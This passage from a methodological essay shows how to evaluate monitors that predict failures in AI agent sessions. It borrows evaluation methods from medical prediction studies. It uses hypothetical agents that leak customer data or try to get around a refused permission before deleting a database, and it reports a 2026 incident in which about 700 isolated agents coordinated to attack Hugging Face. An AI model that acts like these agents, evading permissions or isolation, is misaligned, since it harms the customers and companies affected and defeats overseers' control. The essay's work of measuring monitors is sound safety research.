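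If an agent copies a customer's data at step 150 and posts it publicly at step 190, reviewers might record the failure at step 190. A predictor that raises an alarm at step 160 would then appear to be 30 steps early, even though the agent had already copied the data. Reviewers should therefore mark both the first harmful step and the step at which the harm became obvious.

### Sepsis scores before treatment

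The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much accuracy can depend on clinicians' suspicion. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, with a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at the threshold they examined. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives Epic's own AUROC range as 0.76 to 0.83 and reports a pooled value of 0.65 from later outside studies. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team thought Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined onset differently, using billing codes.

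Scoring patients only before they meet the sepsis criteria does not remove the effect of suspicion, because doctors often act earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-offs:

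| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the share of stays that involved sepsis (4.9%), so the alarms were uninformative. The cut-off that mattered most was the blood culture, which doctors order when they strongly suspect an infection. The AUROC was 0.53 before the blood culture order and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. Antibiotic prescriptions were also among the model's inputs, so its predictions could partly reflect the doctor's opinion.

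But suspicion explains only part of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86 hours, so using the highest score of the whole stay favoured the model. With the earlier cut-offs, this advantage may have reversed, because patients with sepsis had a median of only 5 hours before they met the criteria. The model also had less data, because patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

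To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for those made before the first order, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from having shorter and earlier records, and 0.06 from losing the traces of doctors' suspicion, though the split is approximate because the two models differ in other ways.

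Results for the second version, which each hospital system trains on its own data, look much better. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not influence their orders. They report no significant loss of performance before treatment.

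That conclusion is stronger than their data support. They set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the culture or the antibiotics, so a cut-off at those orders removes little or nothing. The lactate test is not used to set the onset, and a cut-off there lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. Since AUPRC depends on the base rate, the cut-off probably also changed which visits were included. Unlike the first version, the second does seem to give doctors some information they don't already have, but it is hard to say how much.

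An agent log can contain similar signs of suspicion, such as a user typing "stop", an automatic monitor issuing a warning, or an administrator withdrawing a permission. A fixed gap of ten steps won't reliably exclude these entries, because people notice problems at different speeds. It is better to end the usable record at the first sign that someone has noticed, as Kamran and colleagues do.

### Removing the last months before a cancer diagnosis

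Cancer researchers more often remove a fixed period of data before the diagnosis. In the Danish data, hospitals recorded about five times as many diagnoses per month in the last three months before a pancreatic cancer diagnosis as six to twelve months before it. The codes that contributed most to the prediction within six months of the diagnosis included jaundice, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs, and some of these codes are close to being the diagnosis itself. Further back, type 2 diabetes contributed more.

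Placido and colleagues trained further models without the last 3, 6 or 12 months of data before the cancer diagnosis. For cancer within three years, the AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827. The loss was larger among the people with the highest scores, who are the only ones a screening programme would examine. With the full data, cancer was 105 times as common among the top 1,000 in a million as in the population. When training left out the last three months, it was 48 times as common. For cancer within one year in people over 50, precision in this top group dropped from 32% to 7%. They estimate that the full model would find roughly 320 people with cancer, of whom at least about 70 would be newly identified as high-risk.

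This exclusion from the training data keeps the model from relying on late signs, but the test needs its own gap. Researchers can't set that gap by counting back from the diagnosis, just as they can't set an index date that way. *PANCDetect*, another pancreatic cancer model, masks the last 6 to 60 months before the diagnosis and describes the task as predicting a diagnosis "within N months". With the last 12 months masked, however, the model's input contains only records from a year or more before diagnosis.

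A usable gap runs forward from the index date, so some patients may be diagnosed during it. If the model flags one of these patients, counting the flag as a false alarm would be unfair, since a doctor who followed it up would find cancer. But counting it as a success would count detection of late signs, which the gap is meant to exclude. The researcher can report these patients separately.

The gap should be at least as long as the time needed to act on a warning plus any typical delay between onset and recording. A longer gap usually makes prediction harder. In the study of early-onset gastrointestinal cancer, Fan and colleagues found that AUPRC generally fell as they required more lead time.

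### The prediction horizon

A short prediction horizon favors predictors that use signs appearing just before the failure. A long one also favors predictors that use stable traits, such as a patient's age or the difficulty of an agent's task, which help identify records that will fail at some point but are little help in predicting when.

Wong and colleagues found that a longer horizon lowered the AUROC per score but raised precision, both at Emory and in Michigan. At Emory, extending the horizon from 4 hours to the rest of the stay lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and raised precision from 4% to 14%. The gain in precision is misleading because it comes from the higher base rate. The published recall, false-positive rate and precision imply that about 0.3% of all scores preceded sepsis within 4 hours and about 3% preceded it at any later time in the stay. A flagged score was therefore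 roughly 14 times as likely as an average one to be followed by sepsis within 4 hours, but only about 4 times as likely over the rest of the stay.

Placido and colleagues found a smaller drop in ranking performance, from an AUROC of 0.908 for cancer within one year to 0.879 within three years. At a fixed threshold, their model detected 8% of the cancers that occurred about a year later and 4% of those that occurred about three years later. Reporting recall by time to failure shows whether a good result over a long horizon comes mostly from failures early in that horizon.

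The prediction horizon should match the period in which the response to an alarm is useful. If an alarm leads a reviewer to watch an agent's next 20 steps, a failure 80 steps later shouldn't count as a success, even if the session was risky all along.

### Records that end before the horizon does

With a long horizon, more records end before their outcome is known, which statisticians call censoring. A session still running at step 70 when the team exported the log is censored, because it may have failed later. A session that finished its task at step 70 counts as a non-failure, because it can no longer fail.

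Suppose a predictor flags 10,000 sessions and the horizon is 100 steps. The log covers the whole horizon for 6,000 of them, but only the first 50 steps for the other 4,000. Of the sessions that have not failed by the start of each half of the horizon, 10% fail during that half. The true precision is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The log shows 1,000 failures in the first half and 540 in the second, and 3,600 sessions have an unknown outcome.

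| Treatment of the 3,600 unknown outcomes | Calculation | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as non-failures | 1,540 / 10,000 | 15.4% |
| Leave them out | 1,540 / 6,400 | 24.1% |
| Weight the second-half failures by 1/0.6 | (1,000 + 900) / 10,000 | 19.0% |

Leaving out the short records without a failure gives too high a figure, because the 400 early failures among the 4,000 short records are still counted. The weighting works like sampling weights. The log covers the second half for only 60% of the sessions, so each failure there counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, failures. A survival curve gives the same answer by multiplying the proportions of sessions that get through each half without failing.

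Both corrections assume that the missing stretches are as risky as the observed ones. This is reasonable if the export happened at a fixed time for all sessions, but not if users tend to shut down sessions that are going wrong, since those would have been more likely to fail.

Researchers often exclude censored patients instead. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* required three years of follow-up after the prediction date for patients without cancer. This makes their negative labels reliable, but it can inflate the share of cancers in the test set, as in the second row of the table. For cancer-free patients, Placido and colleagues used only records that ended at least two years before the last available data, mainly to avoid including undiagnosed cancers. Two years is shorter than their three-year and five-year horizons, so some of these patients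 may have developed cancer after their records ended. The disease is so rare that this probably affected few labels.

### Warning signs in the last ten steps

In a hypothetical session, an agent works for 200 steps and deletes a customer's database at step 201. The only warning signs are in steps 191 to 200, when it tries at every step to get around a refused permission. A monitor scores the session at every tenth step, using only earlier steps, and raises an alarm if at least 30% of the steps in its window contain such an attempt.

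With a window of 10 steps, the score at step 200 covers steps 190 to 199. Nine of these contain an attempt, so the monitor raises an alarm. At step 190 it had nothing to go on. The alarm at step 200 is therefore the only one in the session, but the reported recall per score varies from 0% to 100%:

| Window | Gap | Horizon | Scores that should be flagged | Scores flagged | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
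| 10 steps | None | 10 steps | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 steps | None | 50 steps | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 steps | None | 200 steps | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 50 steps | None | 10 steps | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 steps | 5 steps | 50 steps | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The monitor behaves the same way in the first three rows. A longer horizon lowers recall because it includes earlier scores, from before there was any sign of the failure. The 50-step window misses the failure because nine attempts in 50 steps are only 18%. With a gap of five steps, the alarm at step 200 comes too late to count.

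If the researcher instead removes the last five steps before the failure and scores the session there, the monitor's window covers steps 186 to 195, which contain five attempts, and it raises an alarm. The test would show 100% recall five steps before the failure, but a monitor that runs at every tenth step never scores a session at step 196. If the log export stops at step 195, the log doesn't include the failure. With a 50-step horizon, every score from step 150 onwards then has an unknown outcome, and a researcher who ignores censoring would label them all harmless.

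Scoring at every step would help, because with the 10-step window the first alarm would come at step 194, seven steps before the deletion. That is enough if the system can automatically block the next command. If a person has to read the session first while the agent takes 20 more steps, the test should use a gap of 20 steps, and the correct recall for this session is zero.

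## How should performance be scored when failures are few and alarms repeat?

A monitor that scores an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose its false-positive rate is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent. A harmless session of 200 steps then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and a session of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. If every session in the example log had 200 steps, the monitor would flag about 181,000 harmless sessions. Even if it also caught 160 of the 200 failures, reviewers would have to open more than 1,100 flagged sessions for each failure they found. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

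Real steps are rarely independent, and false alarms tend to come in runs because whatever misled the monitor at one step is often still in its observation window at the next. If the same number of falsely flagged steps came in runs of ten, the monitor would flag only about 2% of harmless sessions. The rate per step doesn't determine the rate per session, so the researcher has to count flagged sessions directly.

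### Steps, sessions, alarms and failures

Take a session that fails at step 201, in which the monitor flags steps 60, 61, 62, 140 and 195 to 198. A flag is correct if the failure follows within 20 steps. The same eight flags give three different results:

| Unit | Count | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4 of the last 20 steps flagged; 8 steps flagged in all | 20% | 50% |
| Session | 1 failing session, flagged | 100% | 100% |
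| Failure and merged alarm | 1 failure with a timely alarm; 1 of 3 alarms correct | 100% | 33% |

The step-level recall of 20% is too harsh if one timely alarm is enough to stop the agent. The session-level figures are too generous, because they would be the same if the monitor had flagged only step 60, long before anything went wrong. A team that wants to know how a live monitor will perform needs the last row, which uses these measures:

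failure-level recall = failures with at least one correct alarm / all failures

alarm-level precision = correct alarms / all alarms

false alarms per thousand sessions = 1,000 × false alarms / all sessions

Lead time is the number of steps from the first correct alarm to the failure, here six. Average lead time can mislead because it covers only the failures the monitor caught. A better monitor that also catches some failures at the last moment may have a lower average. The share of all failures caught at least ten steps ahead doesn't have this problem, because its denominator includes missed failures.

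Other fields have similar measures. When a scan may contain several tumours, radiologists plot recall against the average number of false findings per image. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on measuring the performance of medical AI, describes this method. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports alerts per 10,000 transactions to measure investigators' workload. Results are hard to compare without an agreed unit. The review *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* found that studies' methods varied so much that comparing their results was difficult or impossible.

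### Merging repeated alarms

The third row of the table lists three alarms because flags that are close together count as one. An alarm stays open until the monitor has gone ten steps without a flag, so steps 60 to 62 form one alarm, step 140 a second and steps 195 to 198 a third. Without merging, ten flags in a row on the same suspicious command would count as ten correct alarms for one failure, or ten false alarms for one mistake by the monitor.

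The result depends on the merging interval. With an interval of 100 steps, all eight flags become a single alarm that opens at step 60. If the researcher judges the alarm by its first step, it comes 141 steps before the failure, so it counts as a false alarm and the failure counts as missed. If any overlap with the last 20 steps counts as a detection, recall and precision are both 100%. The scoring rule should match what the reviewer would see. If the system sends one message at step 60 and nothing after it, only step 60 should count.

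Merging matters less when a failure continues once it has started, but the score then depends on how long the failure lasts. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors meant to detect when an AI agent's surroundings no longer resemble those it was trained in. If the change comes at step 50 of a 1,000-step run, about 95% of the steps are positive, so a detector that guesses at random has a precision of about 95%. The benchmark also scores detectors at matched times so that the long stretch after the change doesn't inflate their results. The weakest detectors scored close to chance on that comparison.

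### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises the whole ranking, including thresholds that no team could use. Two invented detectors for the example log show how much this can hide:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failures caught | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms | 100 | 249,950 |
| Precision | 50% | 0.06% |

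A small team could use detector A, but with detector B it would have to review a quarter of the log. The AUROC doesn't distinguish between them because it weights every part of the false-positive scale equally. False-positive rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that scale, although a rate of 0.1% already means 1,000 false alarms in the example log.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that this is not a defect, because AUROC is meant to describe a classifier independently of the base rate. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as the ratio of positives to negatives went from 1:1 to 1:99. Precision at the same point on the ROC curve was 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99, and it would be about 0.01 at the example log's ratio of 1:4,999.

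For people who care mostly about the highest-scoring records, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit. Their limit of 10% would be far too high here because it allows 100,000 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object that any such limit isn't based on the costs of the decision, because the false-positive rate a team can tolerate depends on recall and the base rate.

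### AUPRC in a sample and in the log

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the base rate because precision does. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of failures in the data. This baseline is 0.17 in a sample of 200 failures and 1,000 controls, and 0.0002 in the example log.

The example detector, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, has an AUPRC of 0.79 in the sample and 0.013 in the log. (These figures use average precision, a common way to calculate the area, which weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there.) Another detector with an AUPRC of 0.30 on a full log would be far better than this one, even though 0.30 is lower than the 0.79 measured in the sample. With sampling weights, the researcher can estimate the AUPRC for the full log from the sample.

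Dividing AUPRC by its chance level does not make scores comparable across different base rates. The example detector scores 4.7 times the chance level in the sample and 63 times in the log. In the sample, no detector could exceed 6 times chance, because AUPRC cannot be higher than 1. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it and rescaling the range. None of these removed the effect of the base rate, which depends on the shape of each detector's curve. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect wrong tool calls from a language model's internal activations, divides by the chance level to compare results across models with different error rates.

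### Is AUPRC better for rare failures?

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when failures are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing for it. Of the other 257, 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. McDermott and colleagues consider it wrong, and their argument starts from a comparison of the two formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen failure, FPR(t) the share of non-failures that score above t, F(t) the share of all records that do, and π the base rate. Then

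AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

where E is the average over failures. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by F(t). At a threshold that flags one record in a thousand, AUPRC gives a false-positive rate ten times the weight it has at a threshold that flags one in a hundred. AUPRC therefore mostly rewards improvements among the highest-scoring records, whatever the base rate.

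Suppose a predictor ranks ten records and the only two failures are in second and ninth place. Moving the failure in second place up to first raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.56, and so does moving the one in ninth place up to eighth. The AUPRC rises from 0.36 to 0.61 with the first move, but only to 0.38 with the second.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how the model will be used. They recommend AUROC if the use is not yet known, or if missed cases are much worse than false alarms, because the team will then set a low threshold. AUPRC suits searches where false alarms are expensive and only the top candidates are examined further, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

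They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In their simulations, one group had a base rate of 5% and the other 1%. Choosing model changes by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and in one version made it worse in the second. On four real datasets the effect was mild, with mixed results where the groups had similar base rates. In an agent log, the groups could be customers. If one customer's sessions fail five times as often as the rest, a team that selects detectors by AUPRC may choose one that works mainly for that customer.

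Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that AUROC misleads when events are rare, and add that AUPRC ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation. Many still favor AUPRC. *ESR Essentials* calls it far more informative at low prevalence, arguing that the many true negatives can make AUROC misleadingly high. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* made AUPRC its main measure because a model that rarely predicts the outcome correctly can still have high accuracy and a low false-positive rate. That is true of accuracy, but a model that flags nobody has an AUROC of only 0.50, even though its false-positive rate is zero.

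*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* tested models on recognising a tumour marker present in about 21% of the tissue slides. Their AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 looked marginally useful, but their AUPRCs were only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the default threshold they found 7% to 8% of the positive slides. This low recall is the most alarming figure, but it results from the choice of threshold, an effect that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows.

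The disagreement is partly about what AUPRC is for. Its supporters want readers to see when precision will be poor, and a low AUPRC can show them that. McDermott and colleagues ask which measure to use when choosing the better of two models, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the values look high or low. AUPRC's emphasis on the highest scores is reasonable for the example log, because no team will read 100,000 sessions. But a team that knows how many sessions it can read doesn't need to average over thresholds.

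### Results at a threshold the team would use

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early oesophageal cancer, points out that neither area under the curve alone shows the burden of false alarms. Results at a stated threshold do show it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* reports recall at a threshold chosen to give about 90% precision, and the share of laundering found in the highest-scoring K% of transactions. The second measure suits a team that reviews a ranked list until its time runs out.

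An ROC curve doesn't replace such figures, because it is usually plotted without thresholds. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, found that 52 of 86 validation studies showed a curve without thresholds and only one showed a curve with several. They tested a model with an AUROC of 0.77 that predicts whether cancer remains after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. At a risk threshold of 20%, considered reasonable in earlier work, it caught 99% of the patients with remaining cancer but also flagged 93% of those without. The shape of the curve also varied enormously between simulated samples with 11 events, and still considerably with 110.

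Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit as well, which subtracts the cost of false alarms from the failures found. Suppose a team is willing to read up to 100 sessions to find one failure. It then accepts 99 false alarms per failure, so each false alarm costs 1/99 of a failure found. For the example detector, with 160 failures caught and 9,998 false alarms, the net benefit is

160 − 9,998/99 = 59.

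The detector is worth as much to this team as one that finds 59 failures without any false alarms. If the team were willing to read only 50 sessions per failure, the net benefit would be 160 − 9,998/49, or −44, and the team would do better without the detector. Papers usually divide net benefit by the number of records.

### How uncertain the figures are

A recall of 80% could mean that a detector caught 160 of 200 failures or 16 of 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 85% in the first case and from 56% to 94% in the second. A detector that caught 16 of 20 failures could therefore miss almost half of all failures in the long run, or almost none.

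AUROC is also unreliable when failures are few. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random predictions at different ratios of positives to negatives. The average AUROC stayed at 0.5, but it varied so much between runs that a run could reach about 0.75 by chance. Such variation is expected with a single failure, which is equally likely to land anywhere in a random ranking. With 20 failures and many controls, a useless detector still has an AUROC above 0.61 about one time in 20, so a team that tries 20 useless signals can expect one to look mildly promising.

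The false-positive rate is hardest to interpret when no false alarms are observed. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarm in n independent controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no false alarms in 1,000 controls, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%. In the example log, that rate would produce 3,000 false alarms and, with 160 failures caught, a precision of 5%.

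To show that precision is at least 50%, the team has to show that the detector would raise at most 160 false alarms across the 999,800 harmless sessions, a rate of 0.016%. By the rule of three, this takes about 19,000 controls with no false alarms. If one control triggers a false alarm, the team needs about 30,000. A detector that only just meets the standard would almost always fail this test. Even a detector with a true precision of 67% would get through 19,000 controls without a false alarm only about 22% of the time.

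If the detector is practical to run on the whole log, estimating its precision from a random sample of the flagged sessions takes much less work. If 65 of 100 sampled sessions are real failures, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 55% to 74%.

### How many failures a validation needs

Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb that an external validation, which tests a model on data its developers did not use, needs at least 100 events (here, failures). Richard Riley and colleagues have replaced it with formulas based on the precision the researcher wants. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) explains that these formulas give the smallest sample that estimates calibration, discrimination (how well the model ranks records) and clinical utility precisely enough. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models*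 (2023) lists the four quantities to estimate: the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the c-statistic and net benefit. The researcher supplies the expected base rate, the spread of the model's predictions and the desired width of the confidence intervals, calculates a sample size for each quantity, and uses the largest.

When failures are rare and non-failures plentiful, the number of failures largely determines the width of the intervals. The standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is then close to 1/√(number of failures). For AUROC, the formulas use an approximation by the statistician Robert Newcombe. Together with the exact interval for recall, they give these 95% confidence intervals:

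| Failures | Recall of 80% | AUROC of 0.90 | Observed-to-expected ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% to 94% | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 1.55 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.87 to 1.15 |

At the example log's base rate, collecting 100 failures takes about 500,000 sessions. That many failures may be enough to choose between detectors with recalls of 50% and 80%, but not to show that a detector's recall exceeds 75%.

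### One incident or 700 failures?

All these intervals assume that each failure is a separate piece of evidence, which can be far from true. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents shared methods and assigned each other work. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

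The attack counts as one failure when scoring whether a monitor would have noticed it. A monitor that catches only 1% of attacking agents would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700 attacking agents if its misses were independent. But agents that share methods may all escape the monitor in the same way. For scoring how well a detector recognises an agent that has joined an attack, there are 700 examples, though all come from the same attack.

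A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much 700 related examples are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the detector's results for two agents in the same incident, m related failures carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 700 failures, that is 88 if ρ is 0.01 and only 10 if ρ is 0.1. One incident can't reveal the value of ρ, because estimating it requires comparing several incidents.

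When a log contains several incidents, the researcher can resample whole incidents instead of sessions. Suppose 150 of the 200 failures in the example log came from one incident and the other 50 were unrelated, which makes 51 incidents. The detector caught 140 of the 150 and 20 of the 50, so its recall is again 80%. The researcher draws 51 incidents at random with replacement, keeps all the failures in each one drawn, and calculates recall. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

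The large incident is missing from 36% of the draws, and recall in those is around 40%. In some others it appears two or three times, and recall is above 85%. The interval runs from about 29% to 89%, compared with 74% to 85% when the researcher treats the sessions as independent. Because the wider interval depends so heavily on one incident, it is only approximate, and the report should also give recall separately for the large incident (93%) and for the others (40%, with an interval of 26% to 55%). If every incident counts equally, recall is 41%, which is more relevant to a team worried about the next, unrelated failure.

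The researcher also has to decide where an incident begins and ends. METR mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research, whose staff member took part in the investigation, notes that OpenAI has said agents used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that a compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. These could be one incident or several. The cautious choice is to group everything with a shared cause or shared messages, then repeat the analysis with narrower groups to check whether the result changes. The roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack belong in the same group, even if they serve as controls.

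Controls can also be related when nothing has gone wrong. If the 1,000 controls without a false alarm are repeated runs of 100 scheduled jobs, and the detector reacts to each job the same way every time, the team has effectively tested only 100 cases. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the false-positive rate instead of 0.3%.

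## What if some failures were never found, or were prevented?

In the example log, 200 sessions contain a failure and the detector flags 160 of them. Nobody could be this certain about a real log, because a team knows about a failure only if someone found it, and people mostly check sessions that led to an alarm or a complaint. Other failures never happen because someone acted on an alarm or a permission system blocked the agent. In both cases, the log is missing an outcome that the team needs to validate the detector.

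### Missed failures in unread sessions

Suppose reviewers read all 10,158 flagged sessions and find the 160 failures, then read a random 5,000 of the 989,842 unflagged sessions. The unflagged sessions include 40 failures, so the reviewers can expect to find 0.2 of them. If they find one and the team pools the two sets of sessions, the pooled recall is 160 out of 161, or 99%, instead of the true 80%. The pooled false-positive rate is 67% instead of the true 1%, because the detector flagged 9,998 of the 14,997 harmless sessions that the reviewers read.

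This is verification bias, which arises when reviewers are more likely to check a record for failure if the detector flagged it. Estimated recall is too high because reviewers never read most of the failures the detector missed. The estimated false-positive rate is also too high because they never read most of the harmless sessions it didn't flag. Precision is correct here because the reviewers read every flagged session.

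In medicine, patients with an abnormal exercise stress test usually get angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, while those with a normal test usually don't. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of coronary artery disease, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. These reviews are decades old, so the bias may be less common now.

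The standard correction is named after Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Let n₁ be the number of flagged records, n₀ the number of unflagged ones, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of failures among the records that reviewers checked in each group. Then

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀).

This gives each unflagged session that the reviewers read a sampling weight of 198, so finding one missed failure puts recall at 160 out of 358, or 45%. As in the two-phase design of Holtman and colleagues, the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include a missed failure:

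| Missed failures found in 5,000 reviews | Chance of this result | Pooled recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 99% | 45% |
| 2 | Under 2% | 99% | 29% |

The correction works better when reviewers find several missed failures. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan that looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, recall is 91% and the false-positive rate is 42%. The correction changes these to 57% and 9%, so the scan now appears to miss many cancers but raise few false alarms. But if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%.

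Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, with a test whose true AUROC was 0.75. When about 10% of the people had their disease status checked, mostly those with high test results, the corrected AUROC was right on average, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Resampling the data doesn't show all of this uncertainty, because a sample with no missed cases produces only resamples with no missed cases. They found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

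By contrast, in a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, seven or eight more or fewer cases would have changed the corrected recall of 65% by only about three points. Reviewers would have to read about 792,000 unflagged sessions to find 32 of the 40 missed failures in the example log by random sampling.

The correction also assumes that, among sessions with the same detector result, whether a session was read did not depend on whether it contained a failure. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Suppose the 5,000 unflagged sessions came from customer complaints and contained 15 failures. Applying the formula as if they were a random sample would give an estimate of 2,970 missed failures and a recall of 5%.

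The correction can be moderate in real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, the Begg–Greenes correction lowered recall from 97% to 86% and hardly changed the false-positive rate.

### Reading where a second signal points

Complaints are a good place to look for missed failures if the analysis accounts for how reviewers chose the sessions. Suppose complaints, or another signal that doesn't depend on the detector, mark 10,000 of the unflagged sessions, and these contain 30 of the 40 missed failures. If reviewers read a random 5,000 of the 10,000, they find about 15 failures, and each counts as two because they read half the sessions. Among failures marked by the detector or the second signal, the detector's estimated recall is 160 out of 190, or 84%. Sampling variation would move this estimate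 between roughly 80% and 89%, which is much better than having to choose between 45% and 100%.

The researcher applies the same formula separately to each combination of signals. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for three prostate cancer screening tests, where the decision to verify a man's condition could depend on all three results.

The other 10 missed failures are among the 979,842 sessions that neither signal marked. If reviewers checked another 5,000 of these sessions at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding none of the 10, and finding one would lower the estimated recall to 41%. These reviews are still worth doing because they can reveal a large class of failures that neither signal marks. If there were 1,000 such failures, the reviewers would find about five. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, a study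 of animal-disease surveillance, similarly combined targeted sampling of high-risk farms with a baseline random sample to keep the survey representative.

During a study, researchers can change the share of each group that reviewers read, as long as they record the shares used. In *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, the researchers planned to interview 54% of the pregnant women who screened positive for depression and 6% of those who screened negative. When fewer women screened positive than expected, the researchers raised the share for those who screened negative to one in six.

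If the second signal is independent of the detector, you can also estimate recall without reviewing the sessions that neither marked. Suppose the second signal marks 150 of the 200 failures, and the detector flagged 120 of these. Estimated recall is then 120 out of 150, or 80%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from the share of marked animals they catch again. But two signals often find the same obvious failures, which makes the estimate too high. If the second signal marked 144 of the failures the detector caught and only 15 of those it missed, the estimate would be 144 out of 159, or 91%. A complaint from a customer who saw the damage is more likely to be independent of the detector than the output of another model reading the same transcript.

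### Labels from the detector or from a similar model

A team with too few reviewers may let a language model label the sessions. If the detector itself supplies the labels, its measured recall and precision are both 100% by definition. Labels from a different model can also inflate these figures, though by less, if that model makes mistakes similar to the detector's.

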